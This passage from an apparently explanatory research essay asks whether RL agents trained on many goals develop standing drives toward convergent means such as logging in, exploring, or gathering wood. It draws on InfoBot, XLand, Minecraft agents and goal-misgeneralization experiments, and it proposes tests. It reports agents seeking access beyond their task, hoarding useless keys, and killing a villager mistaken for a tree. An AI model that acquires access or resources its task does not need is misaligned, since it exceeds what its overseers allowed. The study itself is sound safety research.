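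But the tasks required logging in, so an agent with only shared competence would have logged in too. The experimenters could test for a standing drive by giving the agent tasks it can complete on the public pages, leaving the login details where it can find them, and telling it that no further tasks will follow. If it still logs in, it is seeking access that neither its current goal nor a later one requires.

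## Default habits and exploration shared across tasks

An agent that logs in to every site it visits may just have learned that logging in is usually the right first step. Researchers can measure how much of an agent's behaviour consists of such habits and how much depends on its current goal. Exploration could be one of these habits, since it helps with almost any goal in an unfamiliar place. Agents trained on millions of tasks explore well, but so does an agent that only ever tries to reach one difficult goal.

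### The default policy

An agent's default policy is the average of its behaviour over its goals:

```
π₀(a | s) = Σ_g p(g) · π(a | s, g)
```

Someone who could see the agent's situation but not its goal should expect it to act this way. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, measure how much the agent's actions depend on its goal by how far they diverge from this default on average:

```
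I(A; G | S) = E[ Σ_a π(a | S, G) · log( π(a | S, G) / π₀(a | S) ) ]
```

Where the goal has little influence, the agent acts much as its default policy would, and the divergence is close to zero. For example, in a T-shaped maze with a possible target at the end of each arm, the agent walks up the stem whatever its goal. The goal affects its choice only at the junction, which Goyal and colleagues call a decision state.

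Suppose the agents in the simulated forest start each episode by choosing whether to gather wood or go straight to their target. Agent A gathers wood for eight of its ten goals, so its default policy is to gather wood 80% of the time. The agent's policy differs from this default by log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits for each of the eight goals that need wood and by log₂(1/0.2) = 2.32 bits for each of the other two, an average of 0.72 bits.

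| Agent | Default rate of gathering wood | Goal dependence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 0.72 bits |
| B | 92% | 0.21 bits |
| C | 100% | 0 bits |
| Ignores its goal and gathers wood 80% of the time | 80% | 0 bits |

Goal dependence distinguishes Agent A from the agent that ignores its goal, which the gathering rate can't do. But low goal dependence does not show that an agent has a standing drive. If all ten goals needed wood, Agent A would always gather it, and its goal dependence would also be zero.

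The default policy is also only an average across goals. Agent A doesn't gather wood 80% of the time under any single goal, and its behaviour without a goal depends on how its network generalises.

### Training a shared default

During training, InfoBot subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward, equal to the goal dependence multiplied by a weight β. The agent then departs from its default only when doing so earns enough extra reward to outweigh the penalty. Goyal and colleagues hoped this would produce habits that also work in new places.

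InfoBot and other agents learned to find an object in a set of nine small rooms and were then tested in larger rooms. InfoBot found the object 81% of the time, compared with 44% for the same network without the penalty and 56% for a standard goal-conditioned agent. It had learned to go straight from doorway to doorway, keeping to the middle of each room, where it could see the whole room. In other mazes it learned to follow the walls. These habits helped with any goal, because the agent could see only a small area at a time and had to search.

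*Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017) had earlier used a similar penalty with a separate policy for each task. Each task policy is penalised for diverging from a shared policy, which learns to match the average of the task policies. In one version, the network scores each action by how common it is across tasks and adds a second score for the current task, which separates common from task-specific behaviour. In a world of two rooms joined by a corridor, the shared policy learned to keep the agent moving along the corridor in the direction it was already going.

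Distral learned faster than standard methods on a set of eight mazes and a set of four navigation tasks. On a more varied set of eight laser tag games, it did not do significantly better than agents trained separately on each game, so a shared default seems to help mainly when tasks have a lot in common. Teh and colleagues also warn that if one task is easy and the others rarely give any reward, every policy may settle on the behaviour that solves the easy task before the agent has learned what the other tasks require. They add a bonus for varied actions to prevent this.

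A penalty of this kind can create a standing drive. Suppose that gathering unneeded wood reduces an agent's reward by c. The best policy under InfoBot's objective multiplies the default probability of each action by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. When the goal does not need wood, the odds of gathering it are therefore the default odds times e^(−c/β). If 80% of goals need wood, and the agent always gathers it for them, this gives

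```
q₀ / (1 − q₀) = (0.8 + 0.2·q₀) / (0.2·(1 − q₀)) · e^(−c/β)

q₀ = 4 / (e^(c/β) − 1), or 100% if this is more than 1
```

where q₀ is again the rate of gathering wood under goals that do not need it. The 4 is the ratio of goals that need wood to goals that don't, so the rate rises with the share of goals that need wood:

| Cost of gathering unneeded wood | 50% of goals need wood | 80% of goals need wood | 90% of goals need wood |
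| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| 2β | 16% | 63% | 100% |
| 3β | 5% | 21% | 47% |
| 5β | 1% | 3% | 6% |

With this penalty, an agent gathers wood it has no use for even when this lowers its reward, and it does so most when wood is a highly convergent means. Ordinary goal-conditioned training has no such penalty. A network trained that way might still behave somewhat as if the penalty were there, since one habit may be easier to learn than ten separate behaviours, but this would need to be tested experimentally.

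### Experimentation in XLand

DeepMind built XLand, a simulated 3D world, to train agents on a much wider range of tasks (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*). Each task combines a landscape with objects, a goal for each player and the behaviour of any other players. Goals combine simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step on which its goal is satisfied. The agent receives its goal and a first-person view, but it never observes the reward.

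Training had three parts. Reinforcement learning updated each agent on tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it, where it rarely scored highly but reliably beat random actions. Several agents trained at once with different settings for choosing tasks, and copies of the better agents replaced the worse ones. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous generation. In a test without choosing tasks by difficulty, performance fell by about 65%.

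DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that by the fifth generation, each agent had trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks. The final agent earned some reward on every test task that was possible to solve. It could also play hide and seek and capture the flag, which were not among its training games.

In one test, the agent had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other. It first pushed all three together, looked at them, and then kept rearranging them. After about 50 seconds it reached a correct arrangement by chance, looked again, and left the cubes alone.

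The agent's experimentation therefore seems to have served the goal. The agent had to recognise success from what it could see, and Stooke and colleagues could usually tell from its internal activity whether it was in a rewarding state. In the cube test, however, its estimate of future reward was still low when it stopped. DeepMind cautions that such behaviour often looks accidental, though it occurs consistently.

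Stopping also earned the agent more reward, because every further move of the cubes risked losing a point per step. The test therefore rules out a strong drive to experiment, but not a habit like Agent B's, which disappears when it reduces reward. An experimenter could look for such a habit by leaving a fourth, irrelevant object within reach and seeing whether the agent plays with it after solving the puzzle.

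Another result bears on whether the agent's habits depended on its goal. In 500 simple tasks, Stooke and colleagues changed the goal partway through an episode. The agent had never experienced such a change in training. It did almost exactly as well with its memory intact as when they erased its memory at the moment of the change, so having pursued the old goal did not noticeably interfere with pursuing the new one.

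The other result looks more like a habit carried over from elsewhere. In a game where two players each needed one of two spheres, the agent more often chose the sphere the other player was not after as training progressed, although this did not necessarily increase its reward in that game. This could be a general habit of avoiding conflict, or the agent may have been unable to tell when avoiding conflict was worthwhile.

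### Later open-ended agents

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced AdA, a DeepMind agent trained in a version of XLand with more than 10^40 possible tasks. Tasks in this version can have hidden rules. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a new object when they touch. The agent gets several trials at each task, and it remembers earlier trials when the world resets. It also observes its past rewards.

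AdA explores in early trials and then uses what it has learned, without further training. In one task it found a solution within seconds and then improved it. Exploring after a first success can still serve the goal, because a better solution earns more reward in later trials.

More recent agents start with knowledge from other sources. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent built on the company's Gemini language model and trained mostly on recordings of people playing video games under written instructions. It follows instructions in games it was not trained on and comes much closer to human performance than its predecessor. In a new world, it can teach itself skills by attempting tasks that Gemini proposes and scores.

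SIMA 2 shows that one agent can now handle a wide range of tasks, but the origins of its habits are hard to trace. If it explored a cave or collected stone without being asked, it might have learned this from human players, from Gemini's general training, or from its own practice on many tasks.

### Exploring with a single goal

A much simpler agent gives clearer evidence about where exploration comes from. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a simulated robot arm the same difficult goal, such as putting a block in a particular bin, in every training episode. The agent received no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. A random policy never succeeded in 600,000 episodes on any of the three arm tasks. The agent first succeeded after an average of about 3,200 to 15,900 episodes, depending on the task.

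Long before that, the agent had learned to move its hand, then push the object, then pick it up. It also did things with no obvious use, such as flipping over the lid it was supposed to put on a box. Once it could reach the goal reliably, it explored less. It succeeded more often than a version that practised on a range of easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people.

The method, contrastive reinforcement learning, represents each state as a vector, or list of numbers. The critic, a part of the network, takes a state and an action and learns to distinguish a state that came later from states that followed other actions. The agent then tends to choose actions whose predicted futures match the goal's vector. Liu and colleagues could not explain why this led to exploration.

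Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, proposed an explanation. Let ψ(s) be the vector for state s, with length 1, and let φ(s, a) be the vector for taking action a in state s. If training makes φ(s, a) match the average vector of the states that follow, then

```
φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = E[ ψ(future state) · ψ(g) ]
```

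The agent acts as though every state gave a reward equal to its similarity to the goal. At first all the vectors are nearly the same, so every state resembles the goal.

Visiting a place without finding the goal makes that place's vector less similar to the goal's. Suppose every state's vector has a component of 0.9 in the goal's direction, and the vectors otherwise have nothing in common. The similarity between two different states is then 0.9² = 0.81, which makes them hard for the critic to tell apart. If the shared component disappears, their similarity to each other and to the goal falls to 0. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that training removes this component under simplifying assumptions, including that the goal's own vector stays fixed. Unvisited places still resemble the goal, so the agent goes there next. When it reaches the goal, the goal becomes one of the later states on that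 path, so the vectors along the path turn towards it and the agent follows the path again.

They tested this by changing vectors by hand. When they gave a patch of a maze the goal's vector, the agent visited that patch far more often, and often detoured through it even in episodes where the agent reached the real goal. When they gave a room the opposite vector, the agent avoided that room. The mechanism also worked without a neural network, in a small program that stored one vector per state. When they replaced the vectors with a table of separate similarity scores, the program needed about 100 times as many samples.

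This exploration depends heavily on the goal. In a maze with an extra dimension that the agent could move through but did not need, it visited about 40% of the available cells, compared with 65% for an agent that received a bonus for novelty. When the small program had a goal that did not exist, it explored the whole maze and then wandered at random, because no place resembled the goal more than any other. But when Liu and colleagues gave their neural-network agent an impossible goal, it tried to get there, got stuck, and left much of the maze unexplored.

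### What many goals may still add

Exploration and useful skills can appear in an agent that only ever pursues one goal, so they alone are not evidence that training on many goals has created a shared drive. In the small program, giving the agent a new random goal in each episode even made exploration worse. Places it had already searched still somewhat resembled the goal, and it often got trapped in them. The random goals were arbitrary vectors, though, so a well-chosen set of real goals might not cause this problem.

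Liu and colleagues' agent pursued only the hard goal, but they trained its policy to reach many of the states it had passed through. The agent performed worse when they trained the policy on the hard goal alone. Training on many goals can therefore improve an agent's skills even if the agent is never told to pursue those goals. The result also depends on the learning method, since several standard algorithms rarely or never reached the same goal.

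Varied tasks may be more important for exploration that continues after training. Liu and colleagues' agent explored while its network was still changing, and explored less once it knew a route. AdA still explores once its network is fixed, because the rules differed between its training tasks and it could not simply memorise a solution. Such training directly rewards an agent for investigating its surroundings, so it could leave the agent with a habit of investigating even when there is nothing to find out.

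AdA could learn when to stop exploring, because it can see which rules are hidden and receives information about the current trial and the time. An experimenter could give it a familiar task with every rule visible and only one trial. If it went straight to the solution, its exploration would be shared competence. If it first tried out combinations of objects, it would have a standing drive to explore, and subtracting a small amount of reward for each combination would show how much reward it would give up to do so.

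## Resource gathering in Minecraft agents

The wood-gathering agents in the earlier examples have real counterparts in Minecraft, a video game in which players collect blocks in a randomly generated 3D world and turn them into tools and buildings. Researchers have built many Minecraft agents that follow instructions, and nearly all of them gather wood. But most goals in the game require wood, so this behaviour is weak evidence that an agent would gather wood it had no use for.

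### Why most tasks start with a tree

A player usually starts with an empty inventory and has to make almost everything. The player turns each log into four planks, and uses planks to make sticks and a crafting table. At the table, planks and sticks can be made into a wooden pickaxe. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds. Players call this progression the tech tree. Wood stays useful throughout because every pickaxe has a handle made of sticks.

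*BAR* (2025) presents an agent that plans by following crafting recipes backwards from the goal. A diamond pickaxe takes three diamonds and two sticks, mining the diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, and so on down to things the agent can collect by hand. According to the paper, most Minecraft tasks start with mining a log.

The training tasks of Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent, show how strong this pattern can be. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, list 20 of them:

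| Tasks | Number | Why they need logs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mine a log; craft planks or sticks; craft, place or open a crafting table; craft or use a wooden pickaxe | 8 | Made of wood |
| Mine cobblestone or coal; craft, place or open a furnace; craft or use a stone pickaxe | 7 | Require a wooden pickaxe |
| Mine iron ore; make an iron ingot; craft or use an iron pickaxe | 4 | Require a stone pickaxe |
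| Mine a diamond | 1 | Requires an iron pickaxe |

All 20 need logs if the agent starts with nothing and follows the usual recipes. Shortcuts include chests of loot and monsters that blow up rock. One of Hafner and colleagues' comparison agents never made a pickaxe in 1,000 episodes but got cobblestone in 6.9% of them.

In the forest example, an experimenter could measure q₀, the rate of gathering unneeded wood, only because two goals did not need wood. All 20 tasks on Dreamer 4's list need wood, so an agent with only shared competence would behave the same on them as an agent that always gathers wood.

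### What Dreamer 4's training rewards

Dreamer 4 first learns a world model from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The world model is a network that predicts how the video of the game will continue after each action. Dreamer 4 then learns to imitate what players did for each task. Finally, it practises by reinforcement learning inside the world model, without playing the real game. It earns a reward only for completing its current task, so mining a log earns nothing when the task is to place a furnace.

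In the diamond test, the agent receives a fixed sequence of 25 prompts. The first is to mine ten logs. Seven of these make the 28 planks that later prompts call for, and the other three can fuel the furnace. The agent got logs in 99.1% of the 60-minute episodes, an iron pickaxe in 29% and a diamond in 0.7%.

Wood comes before diamonds in the order of the prompts, so the agent does not have to work out that diamonds require wood. Its training would hardly have taught it this, because an agent told only to mine a diamond would have practically no incentive to start with a tree. Dreamer 4 takes 20 actions per second, with a discount factor of 0.997 per action, so a reward one minute away is worth 0.997^1200, or 2.7%, of its full value. A diamond 20 minutes away is worth less than 10^−30 of its full value.

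Training also starts from different situations than the test. The clips are about 13 seconds long, and half of them show a player completing one of the tasks. A player who is about to mine a diamond normally has an iron pickaxe already, so more wood would be useless at that moment. Chopping one log would also delay the reward by about three seconds, or 60 steps, which reduces its discounted value by 16%. Dreamer 4's training may therefore discourage unneeded gathering much more than its list of tasks suggests. The diamond test can't show whether it did, because the agent starts that test with nothing.

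### Imitation, milestone rewards and planners

Any competent agent has a reason to gather wood because many Minecraft recipes require it. An agent may also gather wood because it learned from people who did, because it is rewarded directly for doing so, or because a separate planner sets wood as a subgoal. Whether the agent would gather wood it doesn't need depends on which of these causes apply.

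OpenAI's VPT learned mainly by imitation. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained a network to guess a player's key presses and mouse movements from video, then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online videos. They found the videos by searching for phrases like "minecraft survival for beginners" and kept only footage of survival mode, in which players start with nothing and must gather everything. A second network learned from the labeled videos to act like the players. Without any instruction or reward, it chopped trees, made planks and occasionally built a crafting table (0.19 per hour, compared with 5.44 for skilled people).

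Imitation was important because random actions would almost never have produced the behaviour. Breaking a log takes 60 attack actions in a row, so an agent that chose at random whether to attack at each step would succeed with probability 1/2^60. But an agent that copies people also copies their habits, so if players often collect spare wood before exploring, the agent may do the same without any training on many goals.

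Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make VPT the first agent to craft diamond tools with a mouse and keyboard. The agent earned rewards for intermediate steps, with a diamond earning about 20 times as much as a log, according to Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*. They report that the resulting agent reliably goes to the nearest tree and chops four logs. It gets an iron pickaxe in about 80% of episodes, diamonds in 20% and a diamond pickaxe in 2%. Such rewards make wood worth having for its own sake, as in the reward functions that Marklund and colleagues studied, so if this agent gathered too much wood, the reward function would be the obvious explanation.

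*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 as a planner that proposed tasks and wrote programs to carry them out, with the overall goal of "discovering as many diverse things as possible". The agent saved working programs in a library for later use, but the language model itself did not change. Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting. It made wooden, stone and iron tools in all three runs and a diamond tool in one. Its goal was almost entirely to collect things, so its collecting is not evidence of an additional drive.

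More recent systems combine a planner with a separate policy that carries out each step. *Optimus-2* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides a request for a wooden pickaxe into five subgoals, starting with chopping a tree, and its policy pursues them one at a time. The system completed 99% of wood-level tasks, 93% of stone, 53% of iron and 13% of diamond. The planner matters even for simple tasks. The same policy completed only 50% of the wood tasks when GPT-4V planned on its own, without the memory that Optimus-2 adds.

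Optimus-2's training could push its policy both towards and away from gathering unnecessary wood. Training penalises the policy for differing from VPT, which receives no goal. Like InfoBot's penalty in the forest example, this could pull it towards gathering wood whatever its goal. But much of its training data consists of another agent's successful attempts at particular tasks, and the researchers discarded attempts longer than two minutes, which would remove many episodes in which the agent wasted time on unnecessary wood. Li and colleagues tested the policy on collecting seeds and dirt, neither of which needs wood, but measured only the amount of seeds or dirt it collected. Counting the logs as well would have helped show whether it gathered wood it didn't need.

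*MineEvolve* (2026) adds a written memory to the planner. When a series of steps succeeds, such as collecting logs and making planks and sticks, the system stores it as a skill, along with the conditions for using it. It also stores remedies for failures, such as getting a crafting table before retrying a recipe. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the planner, the system completed 55% of the 70 tasks (77% of the easier ones and 40% of the harder ones). If the system began to gather wood unnecessarily, a researcher could look for the cause in the stored skills and delete the entry responsible, but the cause would be harder to find if it were a habit in the policy that carries out the steps.

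| System | Sources of gathering, apart from the recipes | Reported success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VPT before reinforcement learning | Imitation | Logs in 82% of hour-long episodes |
| VPT after reinforcement learning | Imitation and milestone rewards | Diamonds in 20% of episodes |
| Voyager | Planner | A diamond tool in 1 of 3 runs |
| Dreamer 4 | Imitation, task rewards and a fixed list of prompts | Diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes |
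| Optimus-2 | Planner and imitation | 99% of wood tasks, 13% of diamond tasks |
| MineEvolve | Planner and imitation | 77% of easier tasks, 40% of harder tasks |

The systems had different controls, time limits and tasks, so their success rates can't be used to rank them. For example, Voyager acts through code instead of a mouse and keyboard, and Dreamer 4 learned only from recordings.

### Instructions that do not require wood

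The closest thing to a measurement of q₀ comes from Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), who compared STEVE-1, a version of VPT that follows short instructions, with a VPT agent that received no instructions. When told to gather wood, STEVE-1 gathered 4.9 times as much as the uninstructed agent. Under unrelated instructions such as "break a flower", it gathered less wood than the uninstructed agent, as one would expect if the instruction mostly replaces the old habit.

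The test had only ten episodes of two and a half minutes for each instruction. An agent that gathered unneeded wood in 5% of episodes would have a 60% chance of gathering none in ten episodes. Other materials also fit the pattern less closely. STEVE-1 collected 0.7 blocks of dirt when told to break a flower and 2.7 when told to collect seeds. With the best instruction for getting dirt, it collected 26.7, reportedly 75 times as much as it did uninstructed, which implies an uninstructed total of only about 0.4. The extra dirt collected under the seed instruction may just be a side effect of hitting grass to get seeds.

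A bigger complication is that STEVE-1's instructions work well only with a correction called classifier-free guidance. Without it, the agent often ignored the instruction and did what VPT would have done. The correction runs the network twice at each step, with and without the instruction, and combines the scores it gives each action:

```
guided score = (1 + λ) · (score with instruction) − λ · (score without instruction)
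```

If the network is choosing between a tree and a flower, it might pick the tree 80% of the time with no instruction and 60% of the time when told to break a flower. With guidance at λ = 6, the odds of picking the tree after that instruction become 1.5^7 / 4^6, or about 0.004, so the guided agent picks it only 0.4% of the time. Guidance pushes an agent away from its default behaviour, whereas InfoBot's penalty pulls it closer. The guided agent can therefore have almost no drive to gather wood even if the underlying network has a strong one. In experiments, guidance increased the amount of wood that STEVE-1 gathered on request by a factor of 15, so the network's own response to instructions must have been fairly weak.

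STEVE-1's training could also have taught it to gather wood when its goal didn't require any. Lifshitz and colleagues applied hindsight relabelling to stretches of recorded play lasting up to ten seconds, and the agent learned to imitate everything the player did in each stretch. If a player chopped a tree and then broke a flower in the same stretch, the chopping would become part of an example of how to break a flower. The agent performed worse when the stretches were much longer, which the researchers attribute to actions that had less to do with the goal.

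Still, one of their results is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to gather wood. STEVE-1 almost never succeeded when told to make planks, but it succeeded 70% of the time when told to gather logs first and then make planks. An agent that gathered wood regardless of its instructions would already have had the logs it needed. STEVE-1 instead seems to have failed to pursue a means even when its goal required it.

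### No instruction, or wood already supplied

Minecraft agents often gather wood even when they receive no instructions. Hafner and colleagues tested four agents this way, and they got at least one log in 71% to 93% of hour-long episodes. An hour is a long time, though, and one version of their agent got its first log much sooner when prompted to mine logs, in 1.2 minutes on average compared with 5.4 minutes without a task. The results without instructions show what agents trained by imitation do by default. They don't show whether an agent would still gather wood if it had a goal that wood didn't serve.

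Jucys and colleagues gave the version of VPT trained with reinforcement learning enough logs for a crafting table at the start of an episode. On the first attempt, the agent opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went to look for trees. The researchers then needed more than 500 episodes to see this happen again. In most of the others, the agent used the logs and continued its task. It was evidently not compelled to chop trees when it already had the wood it needed, though the researchers did not report how much extra wood it gathered later.

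In another test, the agent had an iron pickaxe and stood in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. It chose the tree in one episode and the diamond in the other. Two episodes are too few to conclude much. Choosing the tree was also not clearly a mistake, because the agent was trained to make a diamond pickaxe and would need sticks for the handle.

One test suggests that the sight of a tree can trigger chopping. When Jucys and colleagues made a villager in brown clothes stand still under some leaves, the agent punched the villager to death in roughly 30% of episodes, apparently mistaking them for a tree trunk. If chopping depends on a visual cue, it might be limited to places that look like forests. The researchers describe these behavioural tests as anecdotes. They also could not test how gathering changed between goals, because this version of VPT always had the same goal.

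### An experiment that could find a drive

Nobody seems to have run the full test that separates skill from drive on any of these agents. To find out whether training on many goals causes unneeded gathering, experimenters would have to train agents without human recordings, milestone rewards or a planner, since these could also cause it.

That is feasible with simpler controls. Dreamer 3, an earlier agent in the same series, learned to collect diamonds from scratch in about 1,400 hours of play, using single actions for crafting instead of mouse movements. Training many agents would take less compute in Craftax, a simplified Minecraft-like game in which researchers have already studied an agent's internals.

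The experimenters could train one group of agents on goals of which 90% require wood, and another on goals of which 50% do. Both groups should have the same number of episodes that require wood, so that they become about equally good at gathering it. The experimenters would then tell every agent to do tasks such as collecting dirt, breaking a flower or swimming across a lake, with trees close to the route. Each agent should start with an empty inventory and have no later goal to save wood for. About 60 episodes per agent would probably be enough to detect even a weak drive.

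If the first group gathered more unneeded wood, the difference would have to come from the mix of goals or from the second group's extra practice at goals that don't require wood. To separate these explanations, the experimenters could train a third group on more wood goals in place of that extra practice. They should also count how much the agents gather of an equally common item that few goals require, in case the agents pick up everything they pass.

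Experimenters could set a deadline so that gathering wood interferes with the agent's goal. At three seconds per log, an agent that stops for four logs loses at least 12 seconds, so they could shorten the time limit until this delay made it miss its goal. The agents would need to see the clock and to have practised with different limits. If an agent still kept chopping and failed to reach the lake, its behaviour would be more than a habit.

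## How widely useful means can become learned goals

In the lake experiment, the agents would earn no reward for wood itself. If they kept chopping even when it made them miss the lake, wood's appeal would have to come from the goals it had helped them complete. Reinforcement learning passes credit back to whatever came before a reward, so something that comes before success under most goals gets a lot of credit. How much of that credit carries over to the remaining goals depends on how well the agent takes its goal into account.

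### How credit reaches a means

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its present state. If V(s) is the estimate for state s, the algorithm compares it after each step with what has happened since:

```
δ = r + γ · V(s') − V(s)
```

Here r is the reward for the step and s' is the state that follows. When δ is positive, things are going better than the critic predicted, so the algorithm raises V(s) and makes the agent more likely to repeat its action. Picking up a log gives r = 0, but δ can still be large if agents that carry logs usually go on to succeed. As training continues, the credit moves back to earlier actions, first the swing of the axe and then the walk towards the trees.

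In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues compare this to secondary reward in animals, where something that predicts food starts to act as a reward itself. A secondary reward loses its effect if it stops leading to the primary one. Similarly, a trained agent would stop valuing wood if it kept learning in a world where wood had become useless, but an agent whose parameters no longer change would continue to value it.

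Suppose that wood is necessary for 80% of an agent's goals, and that the agent succeeds half the time once it has everything its goal requires. Suppose also that the critic's input includes what the agent is carrying but not its goal. Without wood, only 20% of the goals are possible, so average success is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, compared with 0.5 with wood. Picking up wood therefore raises the critic's estimate by about 0.4 if γ is close to 1.

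Now take an item that only one goal asks for, such as a clay pot that the agent has to fetch. Holding the pot is worth 1 under that goal and nothing under any other. With N equally common goals, it is worth 1/N on average:

| Number of goals | Average value of one goal's own target | Average value of wood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.4 |

For a learner that ignores its goal, adding goals reduces the credit for each particular target but doesn't change the credit for wood, as long as the new goals need wood as often as the old ones did. Wood gets four times as much credit as the pot with ten goals, and forty times as much with a hundred. More varied training therefore increases the credit for a common means relative to each target.

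### What the goal input changes

A critic that uses the goal ranks things differently. The pot is worth 1 when the goal is to fetch it, however many other goals there are. Wood is worth 0.5 under the goals that need it and 0 under the other 20%. The figure of 0.4 was the average of these values over all goals. If gathering wood carries a penalty of 0.02, then gathering it on the way to the hill is worth −0.02, and a learner that has estimated this correctly has no reason to do it.

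A real critic's estimate may fall between the goal-specific value and the overall average. If the estimate is 90% goal-specific value and 10% overall average, unneeded wood has an estimated value of 0.04, which is still more than the 0.02 penalty for collecting it. Further training should correct this error, because agents do slightly better on goals that don't need wood when they skip it.

That correction can be very slow. Suppose an agent already gathers wood in 99% of episodes, whatever its goal. In 1,000 episodes, it will receive about 200 goals that don't need wood and skip the wood in about two of them. Because the agent fails half the time for other reasons, the 0.02 difference in reward from skipping is hard to detect. The agent would need roughly 2,500 skips, or 1.25 million episodes at this rate, for the difference to reach twice its standard error. But a few episodes are enough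 to show that wood helps when the goal is to build a hut. The agent would learn the exception much faster if it nearly always succeeded or if the detour reduced its reward more.

An agent can also do damage before further learning corrects its behavior. Ngo and colleagues mention an agent that cut down every tree in its environment while it was still learning, and only later learned to leave some standing so that more could grow.

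### Keys, coins and cheese

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports the best-known experiments on a means turning into a goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained small networks to play simple video games. The agents received no goal as an input, so the experiments are most directly relevant to the learner that ignores its goal.

The agent mentioned earlier that collected too many keys was rewarded for each chest it opened but not for picking up keys. A chest opened as soon as the agent reached it with a key, which used up the key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then reversed the ratio, so that there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them and the detour lowered its discounted return.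 Sometimes it tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying, and spent the rest of the episode on this instead of opening the remaining chests.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it encountered them more often than rewards. They expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback, and a means to a goal often has both properties. But the agent had never encountered a useless key in training, so it had no chance to learn when to stop valuing keys.

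In the CoinRun experiments, the researchers varied how often training contradicted the proxy. The agents that ran past the coin had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably, and raising that percentage helped further.

They also found that, for the agent trained with coins only at the end of levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference, so the critic had linked reward to the place rather than the coin. Yet when they made the final wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. An agent can therefore pursue something other than the states its critic rates highest, and a high estimate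 for states with wood would not by itself establish a drive to gather it.

Chance influences which proxy an agent learns. In one maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this preference for colour in a simpler environment and found that changing only the random seed used in training could switch an agent's preference to shape. About one agent in 500 learned to solve the task in an unusual way. To find out whether many-goal training produces a drive, experimenters would need to train many agents, since a single one might be an exception.

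### Accidental and causal correlations

Training with 20% of goals not needing wood may not prevent a drive to gather it as easily as the 2% result from CoinRun might suggest. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin can lose the entire reward for that level. If the coin is worth 1, ignoring it lowers average reward by up to 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. If gathering unneeded wood loses 0.02 each time, it lowers average reward by 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, a fifth as much, even though the exceptions are ten times as common.

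The more basic difference is in what the agent has to learn. The coin was at the end of the level only because the designers put it there. They could move it without changing the task, and an agent that ignored the end of the level and followed the coin would lose nothing. Wood is correlated with success because huts are made of it. An agent that stopped gathering wood altogether would fail 80% of its goals, so it has to keep gathering wood for those goals and learn not to for the rest. Designers can add more goals that don't need wood, start some episodes with wood already in the agent's pack, or make wood harder to gather, but they can't separate wood from success the way they could separate the coin from the end of the level.

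A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues falls between these cases. They placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and enlarged the region across experiments. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they continued to use the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Going to the corner no longer guaranteed the cheese, but it still brought the agent close. An agent's reliance on a correlation seems harder to remove when the correlation remains useful than when varied training makes it worthless.

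*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* gives related evidence from 108 agents that learned to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Most trained first on one object, such as a black diamond, and then on another, such as a red cross. When the two objects shared a colour or shape, the agents valued that feature more than if it had appeared only in the second stage. They also valued the second object's other feature much less, as though the familiar one already explained the reward. Features of the first object kept some of their value even when the second object lacked them.

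If common means behave like common features, an agent that trains on wood-dependent goals could come to value wood itself and become less sensitive to the rest of its goal. But the parallel is loose, because a colour is part of the target itself and these agents had one fixed goal at a time, with no goal input. An agent that receives a different command in each episode has much more reason to learn what the command means.

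Even then, the command may leave part of the goal unspecified, as it did for the agents in Dorn and colleagues' experiment that pursued a mixture of goals. They attribute this kind of failure to underspecification, where several goals are equally consistent with the reward in training. Commands to real agents rarely specify how much wood or money to keep at the end. If trees usually meant that wood would be useful, seeing a tree could act as the kind of unintended goal input that Dorn and colleagues suspected.

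### When rewarding a means works better

So far the reward has been fixed and only the agent's response to it has changed. There is another way for a means to become an end, which is for some outer process to choose what the agent finds rewarding. Evolution did this for animals. Singh and colleagues express the idea as a search over reward functions. Let F measure success over an agent's whole lifetime. The agent never learns from F directly. It learns from a reward function r, and the search picks the r that leads to the most success on average across a range of environments:

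```
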